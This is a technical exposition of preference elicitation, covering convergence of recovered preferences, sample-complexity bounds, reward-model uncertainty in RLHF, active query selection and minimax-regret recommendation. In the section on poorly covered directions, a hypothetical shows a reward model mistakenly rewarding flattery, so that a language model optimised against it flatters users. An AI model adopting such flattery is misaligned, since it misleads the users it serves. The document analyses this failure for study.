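Suppose that after each answer the questioner picks any preference in the class that fits all the answers so far. By the theorem, these picks converge to the same limit, whichever fitting preferences the questioner picks. If the person's true preference belongs to the class, it is that limit.

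The proof follows the shrinking consistent set:

1. Each answer leaves a closed set of preferences inside the previous one. The whole class is compact, which guarantees that at least one preference survives every answer.
2. Suppose two different preferences survived. Because both are locally strict and continuous, there would be two small regions of items such that one preference ranks everything in the first region above everything in the second, and the other does the reverse.
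3. An exhaustive list of queries eventually includes a pair with one item from each region. The answer contradicts one of the two preferences, so only one can survive.

The conditions hold for expected utility over a fixed list of prizes, as long as the person isn't indifferent between all of them. They also hold for a much broader class of preferences over bundles of goods, where almost the only requirement is that the person strictly prefers a bundle with more of every good. The holiday buyer's preferences could then have any shape, convex or not.

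That broad class has to include some preferences that aren't fully transitive. Birgit Grodal gave an example in 1974 of a sequence of transitive preferences whose indifference curves squeeze together until, in the limit, many of them meet at a single bundle. The limit isn't transitive, because the person is indifferent between that bundle and bundles on several different curves, but not between the curves themselves. Chambers and colleagues avoid this by putting upper and lower bounds on how much an extra unit of any good can add to utility.

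A broad class also lets the questioner test a formula instead of assuming it. An economist might suspect that someone discounts future income exponentially, so that each year of delay reduces its value by the same percentage. If the recovered preferences converge to something else, the hypothesis is wrong. If the economist had assumed exponential discounting from the start, they would only have found the best-fitting discount rate.

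### A consistent sequence with the wrong limit

The requirement that the class be closed sounds technical, but convergence fails without it. Chambers and colleagues give an example in which the items are the numbers from 0 to 1, the person always prefers the larger number, and the questioner allows every locally strict preference. None of the queries includes 0 itself. For each whole number k from 2 upwards, consider the utility function

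u_k(x) = 1 − kx for x up to 1/k, and (kx − 1)/(k − 1) for larger x.

The function with parameter k falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1/k, then rises back to 1 at x = 1. If the smallest number in the first thousand queries is 0.01, the function with k = 200 fits all thousand answers, because it increases everywhere above 0.005. But it ranks 0 above 0.99 and ties it with 1, although 0 is the worst item in the true preference. Smaller numbers in later queries rule out this function, but functions with a large enough k still fit.

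As k grows, the worst item, 1/k, moves towards 0, which is tied for best. In the limit the two merge, and 0 is as good as every other number. This limit is not locally strict, because no number close to 0 is strictly better than a number close to 0.5. The class of locally strict preferences is therefore not closed, and the consistent preferences converge to the wrong preference.

Asking about 0 would rule out this example, but the problem would remain. A utility function can rise and fall any number of times between the numbers a person has compared and still keep those numbers in the right order. Chambers and colleagues show that for any true preference and any queries, some locally strict preferences fit every answer yet converge to total indifference.

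Recovering the preference is difficult because each stage provides only finitely many answers, and continuity restricts preferences over untested items only when the answers are complete. Until then, a continuous preference can change as quickly as necessary between two tested items. *Preference Identification* gives the example of someone who prefers the larger of every two fractions between 0 and 1. Continuity alone then implies that 1 is at least as good as 0, but any finite number of those answers also fits a continuous preference that ranks 0 strictly above 1.

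Assuming that larger numbers are better would solve this example, but only by fixing the whole ranking before the first query. With two or more goods, assuming that more of each is better would still leave every trade-off between them undecided.

### Minimising disagreements

When a person makes mistakes, there may be no preference in the class that fits all their answers. Chambers and colleagues then choose the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. They prove that this estimate converges to the person's true preference if the queries are random and varied enough, exact ties have probability zero, and the person is always more likely to choose the better item than the worse one. The class must still be closed and contain only locally strict preferences.

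The questioner doesn't need to know how often the person errs or how the error rate varies from pair to pair, which avoids much of the risk of choosing the wrong error model. But a bias that makes the person more likely to choose the worse item would still distort the estimate, as the misleading photographs of flats could.

Two quantities determine how many answers are enough. The first, r(η), measures how easily the answers reveal that a preference is wrong. The true preference agrees with a larger share of a person's noisy answers than any other preference does, and r(η) is the smallest possible difference between the two shares when the two preferences are at least a distance η apart.

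In the example with two-feature flats, suppose the thresholds are random and every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. A weight that is off by 0.05 predicts the wrong flat for 5% of queries. On those queries, its predictions match 10% of the answers instead of 90%, so overall agreement drops by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. With logistic errors and k = 10 (the steepness of the choice probability, as in the earlier calculations), the drop is only about 0.006, because the wrong weight and the true one give different predictions only on close choices, which the person gets wrong nearly half the time.

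The second quantity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of queries for which every possible pattern of answers fits some preference in the class. With a single weight, it is 1, because the weight could be on either side of any one threshold, but no weight can be both below 1/4 and above 1/2.

If the VC dimension is finite, the number of answers needed to come within η of the truth with probability 1 − δ is at most on the order of

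(1/r(η)²) · ln(1/δ).

The constant in this bound depends on the VC dimension. The explicit version in the proof requires more than 70,000/r(η)² answers, or over 40 million for the drop of 0.04. The bound's growth rate is more informative than its size. With constant errors, r(η) is proportional to η, so halving η quadruples the bound.

With logistic errors, r(η) shrinks like η², so halving η multiplies the bound by 16. A questioner who knew that the errors were logistic would need only four times as many answers. Part of this difference comes from not assuming an error model, since counting disagreements gives a mistake on a close choice the same weight as any other mistake.

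For strictly monotone preferences over two goods, the VC dimension is infinite. Along a downward-sloping line, a bundle with more of one good always has less of the other. However many bundles on that line are paired up, every pattern of answers fits some preference that favours more of both goods. The estimate still converges, but the theorem doesn't give a rate.

### Learning utilities for a list of prizes

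For expected utility over d prizes, the VC dimension is at most d + 1, so the bound applies. Chambers and colleagues make the prizes' utilities sum to zero, scale the list of utilities to length 1, and measure the distance between two such lists. The person compares random lotteries over the prizes. The chance of choosing the better lottery exceeds one half by at least a constant times the κ-th power of the utility gap, where κ is 0 if the error rate is constant and 1 if errors are logistic.

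They then prove that the number of answers needed is at most on the order of

η^(−(8(d − 1) + 4κ)) · ln(1/δ).

With three prizes, halving η multiplies this bound by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, if errors are constant, and by about a million if they are logistic.

The method is much faster than these figures suggest, because the proof uses only a small part of the disagreement between two preferences. It uses two small balls of lotteries, each with a radius proportional to η². One preference ranks everything in the first ball above everything in the second, and the other does the reverse. The chance that a random query draws one lottery from each ball is therefore only on the order of η^(4(d − 1)).

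But two expected-utility preferences disagree about many other pairs as well. Each preference splits the possible differences between lotteries with a flat boundary, and the two preferences disagree in the wedge between their boundaries. The share of random queries in that wedge is at least proportional to η, however many prizes there are. Counting the whole wedge makes r(η) at least proportional to η^(1 + κ), and the general theorem then gives a bound on the order of

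η^(−2(1 + κ)) · ln(1/δ).

Halving η now multiplies the bound by 4 with constant errors and by 16 with logistic errors. The number of prizes affects the constant factor but no longer the exponent.

### From a preference to a utility function

Recovering a preference means knowing which option the person would choose from every pair. Many utility functions represent the same preference, so the functions a questioner picks may not converge even when the preferences they represent do.

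*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives a simple example. Suppose the questioner already knows the exact preference, represented by u, but after the kth answer writes down the utility function 1 + u/k. Each of these functions ranks all items correctly, but as k grows they converge to the constant 1, which represents total indifference. Even if the constant is adjusted so that the vector of utilities has length 1, the limit is still total indifference.

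Setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 does prevent it for lotteries over money, if the person prefers more money to less. Chambers and colleagues prove that if the preferences converge, utilities on this scale converge too. The result also covers bets on uncertain events, where it recovers the person's beliefs about the probabilities along with the utility of money.

They define the utility of a bundle of goods as the number t for which the person finds the bundle exactly as good as one with t units of every good. A holiday that is exactly as good as (3, 3) therefore has a utility of 3. This scale rules out the drifting functions in the example, because the utility of (3, 3) must always be 3.

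They also bound the error in these utilities when answers are noisy. They assume a limit on how quickly utility can change, a finite VC dimension, and an error rate bounded away from one half. Their theorem states a faster rate than their proof supports. The proof shows only that the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(4d)) for d goods and n answers. Halving that bound takes 256 times as many answers with two goods and about a million times as many with five. As with the lotteries, the proof counts disagreements only in two small regions, so the error may shrink faster than the bound does.

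### Convergence can take exponentially many answers

A method that is guaranteed to converge may still need more queries than anyone could answer. If utility can be any function that never falls when an outcome improves, even finding the best outcome for two people can take exponentially many queries, as Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues prove in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026).

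Suppose each outcome is a vector of scores on d objectives, and the available outcomes are all the vectors of length 1 with no negative scores. Consider those with the same positive score on exactly half of the objectives and zero on the rest. There are 252 such outcomes with 10 objectives, 184,756 with 20 and about 138 billion with 40. None of them is at least as good as another on every objective, so knowing that higher scores are never worse doesn't help to rank them.

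Suppose that each person gives some of these outcomes a utility of 1 and every other available outcome a utility of 0. If both people value an outcome at 1, it has the highest total utility. Finding such an outcome is at least as hard as deciding whether two people's lists have any entry in common, a standard problem in the theory of communication. Solving that problem with probability at least 2/3 requires a number of bits proportional to the number of possible entries, which here grows exponentially with d. Each answer carries at most 1.58 bits, even if people can also answer "equal", so the number of queries must grow exponentially too.

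The proof uses utility functions that jump from 0 to 1, which the convergence theorem for pairwise choices excludes. It also requires the exact best outcome. But the difficulty doesn't depend on the jumps. None of these outcomes beats another on every objective, so a continuous, strictly increasing utility function can rank them in any order. With 20 objectives there are 184,756 outcomes, and finding even one person's favourite takes at least 184,755 error-free answers, because every other outcome must lose at least one comparison.

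Assuming linear utility makes the task manageable because each answer also restricts how the person would compare other outcomes. With 20 objectives, the one-bit bound for narrowing the weights a hundredfold is only 127 queries, and halving the uncertainty in one direction at a time comes close to it. Zilberstein and colleagues give the exponential bound as their reason for assuming linear utilities in their study of heart-transplant policy.

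## Learning reward models for language models

A linear utility also makes it possible to learn preferences over text, where there are far too many possible items to list. Developers of language models ask raters to compare two responses to the same prompt, and use the answers to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

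The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number r instead of words. Training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under the logistic choice model, so each comparison contributes a loss of

log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the two tie, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. Training produces the best-fitting reward function but doesn't show which others would fit almost as well.

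Exact cutting isn't feasible at this scale. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to measure the uncertainty of reward models. One of the data sets it uses, UltraFeedback, has about 62,000 training comparisons. If the reward is linear in 2,000 features and 10% of the answers are wrong, almost certainly no weights fit every answer, and keeping a separate polyhedron for each possible pattern of mistakes would take 2^62,000 polyhedra. If training adjusts the whole network, the reward isn't even linear in the unknown parameters. The boundary between the parameters that fit an answer and those that don't is then curved, and the consistent set may have dents, holes or several separate pieces.

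### The confidence ellipsoid

The problem becomes tractable if developers fix the features, for example as the numbers that a pretrained language model computes just before its final layer, and learn only the weights w. For this case, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) derives a region that contains the true weights with high probability.

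Let x be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in a query. The utility gap is then w·x, measured in units of noise. Let ŵ be the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the vector of weights with the lowest average loss over the n answers, and let S be the average of xxᵀ over the queries. For any direction u, the number uᵀSu is the average of (u·x)², so it measures how strongly the queries test that direction. The derivation has three steps:

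1. The loss curves upwards. Its second derivative is the average of p(1 − p)·xxᵀ, where p is the probability of choosing the first response. If no utility gap exceeds M, then p(1 − p) is at least γ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)). A step Δ away from the true weights therefore raises the loss by at least (γ/2)·ΔᵀSΔ more than the slope at the true weights predicts.
2. The slope at the true weights, g, comes only from noise in the answers. Each answer's error has a mean of zero and a variance of at most 1/4, so gᵀS⁻¹g is at most d/(4n) on average.
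3. The loss at ŵ is no higher than at the true weights. With Δ = ŵ − w, this means that (γ/2)·ΔᵀSΔ ≤ −g·Δ, and −g·Δ is at most √(gᵀS⁻¹g)·√(ΔᵀSΔ). Dividing both sides by √(ΔᵀSΔ) shows that this quantity is typically at most √(d/n)/γ.

With a little more work, the typical case becomes a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(ŵ − w)ᵀS(ŵ − w) ≤ C·(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n),

where C is a constant. The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate. Along an axis where the average of (u·x)² is s, the ellipsoid's width is proportional to √(d/(n·s)). If the queries test that direction regularly, s stays constant and the width falls like √(d/n), the usual rate for logistic errors. If only ten queries ever test it, n·s stays fixed and the width stays the same, however many other answers come in. If no query tests it, the ellipsoid is infinitely long in that direction,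 which is why Zhu and colleagues also assume a maximum length for w.

The bound is loose when some choices are nearly certain. The factor 1/γ is about 10 if the largest gap is 2, and about 150 if it is 5. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) prove a version that replaces this factor with its square root, which is about 12 for a gap of 5. Their ellipsoid also remains valid when earlier answers influence the choice of queries.

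Raters often rank several responses at once. The developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained on such rankings, split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treated each pair as a separate comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method converges to the right weights as the amount of data grows, but that fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more accurate once there is enough data. A ranking of four responses produces six pairs but has only 24 possible outcomes, so it carries at most 4.6 bits, while six independent comparisons could carry six.

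### A direction the data barely cover

Zhu and colleagues also construct a case in which optimising against the estimate goes wrong. In a version with invented features, flattering the user has a true weight of −1 and including an example has a true weight of 0.1. Of 1,000 comparisons, 999 are between two flattering responses, one with an example and one without. The last compares a flattering response with a plain one.

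The rater has a 27% chance of picking the flattering response in that last comparison. If the rater picks it, the maximum-likelihood estimate gives flattery the largest weight allowed, say 2, because the data contain no other evidence about flattery.

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| With an example | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Flattering | −1 | 2 |
| Flattering, with an example | −0.9 | 2.1 |

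There is a 27% chance that a language model trained to maximise the estimated reward will flatter the user and give an example, for a regret of 1. Another million comparisons between flattering responses would not change that chance. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average regret in their example is at least 0.1 for any number of answers. For large data sets, it is about 0.27.

The reward model would look accurate on more data of the same kind, because 999 in 1,000 of those comparisons don't involve flattery. But errors that barely affect accuracy can matter once a language model is optimised against the reward model. If 20 harmful habits like flattery were each tested by a single comparison, the chance that all 20 estimated weights had the right sign would be 0.2%. On average, about five of the habits would get a positive weight, and a language model that maximised the estimated reward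 would adopt all of those.

It therefore matters how well the queries test the directions in which the candidate responses differ, which is called coverage. Zhu and colleagues prove that a cautious policy, or rule for choosing responses (such as a language model), needs less coverage than one that chooses responses by their estimated reward. If the policy rates each response by the lowest reward that the ellipsoid allows, the data only have to cover the difference between the best response and some reference response. In the example, these could be the response with an example and the plain one, which differ only in the well-tested feature.

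### Choosing pairs that add information

Better queries would have made the mistake less likely. If nine of the 1,000 comparisons had tested flattery, the chance of getting its sign wrong would have been about 7% instead of 27%, with almost no loss of precision about examples.

Optimal experimental design is the theory of choosing such queries. Each comparison adds p(1 − p)·xxᵀ to the information matrix H, whose inverse approximates the covariance of the estimate. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of H, which minimises the volume of the ellipsoid. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any predicted utility gap. A new query multiplies the determinant by

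1 + p(1 − p)·xᵀH⁻¹x,

where xᵀH⁻¹x is the current variance of the gap that the query asks about. In the example, a second comparison that tests flattery would double the determinant, while another one about examples would raise it by 0.1%.

Choosing queries to reduce volume is safer here than it was with error-free answers, which can keep making a strip thinner without ever shortening it. This is because an answer with logistic errors adds only a limited amount of information, which makes the greatest proportional difference in the directions where there was least information before.

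Both designs consider only how uncertain each gap is. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that its size matters too if the goal is to predict which response people prefer in every pair of a given pool. If a gap is probably between 0.5 and 3.5, the preferred response is already clear. A gap between −0.4 and 0.6 is less uncertain, but its sign is still unknown. They therefore measure the difficulty of a pool by

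ρ* = min over designs of max over pairs x of xᵀH⁻¹x / (w·x)²,

where a design divides the queries among the pairs and H is the average information per query. Their algorithm works in rounds. It estimates the weights, drops the pairs whose preferred response is clear, and recalculates the best design for the rest.

With high probability, the algorithm classifies every pair correctly after a number of labels (answers from raters) on the order of

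ρ* + d²/κ,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the pool. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that is reliable on all such problems. The ρ* term exceeds it by a factor of at most 1/(8κ_B), again ignoring constants and logarithms. Here κ_B is the value of p(1 − p) at B, an upper limit on the utility gaps, which are also called logits. The factor is 1.2 for B = 2, 19 for B = 5 and about 2,750 for B = 10, so the result is close to optimal only if no choice in the pool is nearly certain.

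The second term in the bound can be much larger than the first. It comes mainly from a warm-up phase, which by the published formula takes about six million labels for 100 pairs with ten features and gaps of up to 2. The algorithm also has to repeat all its later queries, because its confidence bound is valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of queries. In their experiments, Zhao and Jun replaced the warm-up with five labels per feature and kept all the answers.

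They also propose a simpler rule, which asks about the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated gap|.

Suppose a pool has 100 pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1, and labels for one pair give no information about the others. A rule based only on width keeps querying every pair until the hardest is settled, which takes on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels. The simpler rule stops querying each pair once its answer is clear, so it needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200 labels.

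Whether this is the right goal depends on how the reward model will be used. In the flattery example, it takes about 20 comparisons to reduce the standard error of the flattery weight to half the weight's size. The weight on examples takes about 1,600, although a mistake about it does only a tenth as much harm. A rule that aims to classify every pair will use most of its labels on near-ties, which matter little to someone who only wants good responses.

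### When the language model generates the pairs

In RLHF, the language model being trained often generates the new pairs of responses that raters compare. If it never produces a certain kind of response, the raters' answers can't correct the reward model's mistakes about that kind of response. Many theoretical methods therefore give a bonus to policies whose behaviour would be informative, but finding the policy with the largest bonus is computationally intractable in general.

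Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use randomness instead. In each round, their algorithm draws a weight vector from a normal distribution shaped like the confidence ellipsoid, finds a nearly optimal policy for those weights, and asks raters to compare its behaviour with that of the previous policy. The draws vary most in poorly tested directions. In the flattery example, some draws would favour flattery and others would not, so raters would soon compare the two kinds of response. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret over T rounds is at most on the order of √(d³T/γ), so average regret per round falls like 1/√T. A second version collects queries in batches and uses experimental design to select the most informative ones. In experiments, it performed about as well as the first with far fewer queries.

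Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that even the randomness can be unnecessary. Developers usually don't maximise reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the language model before RLHF. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) · e^(η·reward),

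where a larger η means a weaker penalty. No response becomes more than e^η times likelier or less likely than before. Every response that the reference model can produce therefore keeps some chance of appearing, so the raters can correct a mistaken estimate. The greedy algorithm simply uses the best policy for the current estimate and compares its response with one from the reference model.

The total regret of this algorithm grows only as log T. The penalty also helps here, because it makes the policy change smoothly with the estimated reward. A small error in the estimate then adds regret proportional to its square, which falls as 1/n. Without the penalty, a small error can switch the policy entirely from one response to another.

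However, the bound contains the factor e^η, which is 2.7 for η = 1 and about 22,000 for η = 10. Regret is also measured against the best policy under the penalty, which may be much worse than the best possible policy if the penalty is strong.

The bound also grows in proportion to the eluder dimension, which measures how often a new query can reveal a disagreement that earlier queries did not. Consider two candidate functions f and g that predict the raters' choices. The novelty of a query x is the largest value, over all such pairs of candidates, of

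(f(x) − g(x))² / (λ + the sum of (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² over earlier queries xᵢ),

where λ is a small positive constant. The eluder dimension is the largest possible total novelty over T queries, with each query counting for at most 1. For linear functions of d features it is on the order of d·log T, because after a few queries in every direction, two functions that agree on all of them can't differ much anywhere else.

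The eluder dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension. In the example with one weight and constant errors, the VC dimension is 1. But two weights just either side of a new threshold agree on every earlier query and disagree on the new one, so each new threshold adds to the eluder dimension, which is about T. The regret bound is then useless, even though noisy binary search would find the weight quickly. A large neural network may also have a large eluder dimension.

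### Uncertainty in neural reward models

When the reward isn't linear in the parameters, Zhu and colleagues can prove only a bound with an extra term that does not shrink as answers accumulate. Reward models that train the whole network therefore lack a guaranteed ellipsoid. Researchers use several substitutes:

- An ensemble is a group of reward models trained from different random starting points. Its uncertainty about a response is the standard deviation of their scores. To save computing, the members often share one language model and differ only in their final layers or in small added components.
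- Dropout switches off a random part of one network each time it scores a response, and treats the repeated scores as an ensemble.
- A Bayesian last layer freezes the network and calculates a normal posterior over the final weights, which gives the same kind of ellipsoid as in the linear case. If z is the feature vector of a response, its uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The members of an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. If they all train on the same 1,000 comparisons, including the misleading one about flattery, they will all learn to reward flattery. Training each member on a random resample of the data helps, because about 37% of the members would then not train on that comparison. An ensemble can also look uncertain when its members agree on every comparison, because one member may score every response 5 points higher than another. This offset is arbitrary, since adding the same amount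 to every score doesn't change which response is preferred. *RewardUQ* corrects for it by pulling each member's scores towards zero.

*RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a Bayesian last layer on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of final layers beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that freeze the network did much better when the network had already been trained as a reward model, because they depend entirely on its features.

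The predicted choice probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average, and the upper and lower bounds by less than 0.01. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure counts an error only when the true frequency lies outside the bounds, so an interval from 0 to 1 would score perfectly. The intervals also tend to be too wide, because *RewardUQ* combines the highest plausible score of one response with the lowest plausible score of the other. Two responses to the same prompt share many features, and uncertainty about the weights of those features cancels out when the responses are compared.

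Disagreement between reward models is most useful for unusual responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained two reward models on choices generated by a third, which served as the true reward. The correlation between their disagreement and the true reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses. It was −0.70 on responses designed to make them disagree, so strong disagreement there was a good indicator of low quality. These figures relate disagreement to the quality of the response, not to the size of the models' errors, so disagreement may still track errors on ordinary responses.

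*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that a rater who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure give the same label, which makes the reward model's confidence less accurate. It suggests recording how confident each rater is and training on that.

### Active against random selection

Active selection has helped more in some experiments with language models than in others. Zhao and Jun tested their simpler rule on Anthropic's public data set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using a frozen language model and a linear reward. With equal numbers of labels, it predicted held-out choices more accurately on average over 50 runs than random selection and four active methods. D-optimal design did well early on and then levelled off. Asking about the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly but almost caught up.

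Zhao and Jun also used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. When two much larger reward models rated the picks, the new rule did better than all five alternatives under both, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

Other experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training as an implicit reward. *ActiveDPO* (2025) selects 50 comparisons per round and reports better results per label than other selection methods. One of those methods, an active one called APLP, did well on a Gemma model but worse than random selection on Llama 2.

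*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. The researchers trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on responses that the models generated during training, and used other AI models as raters. Active selection barely changed how often the judges preferred the trained model to its starting point, and each round took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that the models' responses are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

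Active selection did prevent some failures. When the smallest Gemma model trained on harmlessness, random selection lowered its average score on general ability tests by 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the score hardly changed. The difference was much smaller for the other models in this test.

The result provides little evidence for or against choosing queries by information gain. Oh and colleagues tested only one method, which first picks the prompts with the most varied responses and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The model already predicts the answers to those pairs most confidently, whereas Zhao and Jun's rule favours pairs whose answer is still in doubt.

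Whether it is worth selecting queries carefully also depends on the price of a label. *ActiveDPO* argues that human labels usually cost far more than the computing needed to select them. If so, even a modest saving in labels can be worthwhile. With AI raters, as in Oh and colleagues' experiments, it may be cheaper to collect more labels on randomly chosen queries.

Active selection has also worked for a smaller problem, finding which language model is best for each kind of prompt. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) choose which two models to compare on each prompt, based on how uncertain the comparison still is. On three datasets comparing language models, their method identified the best models with significantly fewer comparisons than uniform sampling. The number of candidates is small here, and uniform sampling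 wastes many comparisons on models that are clearly not the best.

### Many raters with few answers each

So far we have assumed a single set of reward model weights, but preference data usually come from many people. If 60% of raters choose response A over response B, fitting the logistic choice model gives a utility gap of 0.41 times the noise scale, as if everyone slightly preferred A. The same data would result if 60% strongly preferred A and 40% strongly preferred B.

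In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge and colleagues work out what a questioner can learn about such a population. Each person has a weight vector of length 1, and the distribution of these vectors is unknown. The questioner can query as many people as necessary, but only a few times each.

One error-free answer per person is enough to find the population's average weights. Suppose each person gets a query whose difference vector q points in a random direction, and the developer records q if the person prefers the first response and −q if they prefer the second. The parts of the recorded vector at right angles to the person's weights cancel out on average, so its expected value is a fixed multiple of those weights. Averaging over people therefore gives the same multiple of the population's average weights. With ten features and 10,000 people, the estimate of the average is typically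 off by about 0.04. Because utility is linear, a developer needs only these average weights to find the response with the highest average utility.

One answer per person is not enough to learn how much people differ. Suppose that in one population, half the people love flattery, half hate it, and nobody cares about examples. In another, half love examples, half hate them, and nobody cares about flattery. Any query that involves both features splits both populations evenly, so asking more people one question each cannot distinguish the two populations.

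Two answers per person can distinguish a population that chooses based on flattery from one that chooses based on the number of examples. Each person first chooses between a plain response and one with more flattery and slightly more examples, then between a plain response and one with more flattery and slightly fewer examples. People in the first population make the same choice both times, for or against flattery, while everyone in the second switches. Ge and colleagues prove that two well-chosen queries per person are enough to identify the distribution of weights, even when people make random errors. One query per person is enough if people answer only when their preference is strong.

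Differences between people matter to a developer who cares about more than average utility. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 0.2, while another gives 65% of people 0.9 and the rest −1. The second has a higher average, 0.235, but leaves 35% of people much worse off. Ge and colleagues consider an objective that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. If the multiple is 0.1, the second response scores about 0.14, below the first response's 0.2. A developer might instead want a small set of responses such that most people like at least one, and the best set also depends on how tastes vary.

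These results describe the population rather than individuals, because two answers reveal almost nothing about one person's weights when there are many features. They also depend on giving every weight vector the same length, so a person with weak preferences among the responses counts as much as one with strong preferences. Finally, they require knowing which answers came from the same person, and Ge and colleagues note that preference data sets typically don't keep rater identifiers. Without these identifiers, even hundreds of answers from each rater reveal no more about how tastes vary than one answer per person would.

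## Choosing well while many utility functions remain possible

With linear utility, one answer per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, although it reveals almost nothing about that person's own weights. A decision for a single person can also be settled long before the weights are. Suppose someone has to choose among three flats, with these scores for quiet and closeness to work:

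A = (0.9, 0.2), B = (0.6, 0.6), C = (0.2, 0.9).

As before, w is the weight on quiet and 1 − w the weight on closeness, so

u(A) = 0.2 + 0.7w, u(B) = 0.6, u(C) = 0.9 − 0.7w.

Flat C is best when w is below 3/7, B when w is between 3/7 and 4/7, and A when w is above 4/7. If the person prefers A to B, w must be above 4/7, so A is the right choice. That one answer settles the decision, even though 43% of w's original range is still possible.

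### The smallest worst loss

Before the first answer, any of the three flats could be the best. For this situation, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, propose choosing the item whose worst possible loss is smallest. They define this in three steps:

1. The pairwise regret of x against a rival x′ is the largest value of u(x′) − u(x) over all utility functions u in the consistent set.
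2. The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any available rival.
3. The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret of any item, and the rule recommends the item that has it.

The table shows the maximum regret of each flat before any answers and after three possible ones.

| Answer | Range left for w | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
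| A over C | 1/2 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| A over B | 4/7 to 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B over A | 0 to 4/7 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With no answers, B is the safe choice. Asking the person to choose between A and C halves the interval and cuts the minimax regret to 0.05, whichever flat they pick. Asking them to choose between A and B can leave it at 0.10. This happens when they pick B, and the rule then recommends C, because B could be 0.30 worse than C, while C can be at most 0.10 worse than B.

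The questioner stops once the minimax regret falls below a chosen tolerance. *RIGA* (2023) points out that a tolerance of zero guarantees that the recommended item is the person's favourite.

Critics consider the criterion too cautious. Its recommendation can also change because of options that nobody ends up choosing. Adding a fourth flat with scores (1.4, 0) would switch the recommendation from B to A, because B could then be 0.8 worse than the best flat and A only 0.7. Boutilier and colleagues reply that a few queries usually make the worst-case loss very small, and that a believable prior over utility functions is hard to construct. They add that some clients want a guarantee. Procurement buyers, for example, don't want to "leave money on the table", even if the odds of doing so are low.

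### Searching billions of options

With linear utility, each pairwise regret is the solution to a linear program over the consistent set. A list of 1,000 items has 999,000 ordered pairs, which is feasible, but a product with many optional features can have billions of versions. Boutilier and colleagues modelled 48 million possible houses and 62 billion possible car rentals. Their method avoids listing them by alternating between two optimisation problems:

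1. Find the version with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of threats, each consisting of a rival and a utility function.
2. For that version, find the rival and utility function in the whole problem that make its regret largest.
3. If this regret is larger than the first problem's answer, add the new threat to the list and repeat. Otherwise, the version is optimal.

The search needed only seven threats for the houses and 63 for the cars, and took 0.5 and 15 seconds.

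### Choosing the query that reduces regret

The house model has 160 unknown numbers, each the utility of some combination of features. One of Boutilier and colleagues' strategies uses each query to halve the widest range of values still possible for any of these numbers. Every 160 queries halve an upper limit on the minimax regret, so guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in that limit takes seven halvings, or 1,120 queries.

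Their current-solution strategy considers only the recommended item and its witness, the rival that produces the maximum regret. Each house's utility is a sum of 29 of the 160 numbers, so comparing two houses involves at most 58 of them, and any that the houses share cancel out. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) extends the strategy by choosing the query about these numbers that could reduce the regret most. Boutilier and colleagues found that current-solution queries worked much better in practice than halving the widest range, although only halving had a guaranteed rate.

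When queries are pairwise, a questioner using the current-solution strategy asks the person to choose between the recommended item and the witness. For the three flats, the first query is B against A or B against C, so the questioner misses A against C, the query that guarantees a regret of 0.05. But the strategy can finish sooner if the questioner wants to be certain which flat is best. If the person picks A over B, then A is best, and otherwise comparing B with C identifies the best flat. This takes 1.6 queries on average if w is equally likely to be anywhere, whereas starting with A against C always takes two.

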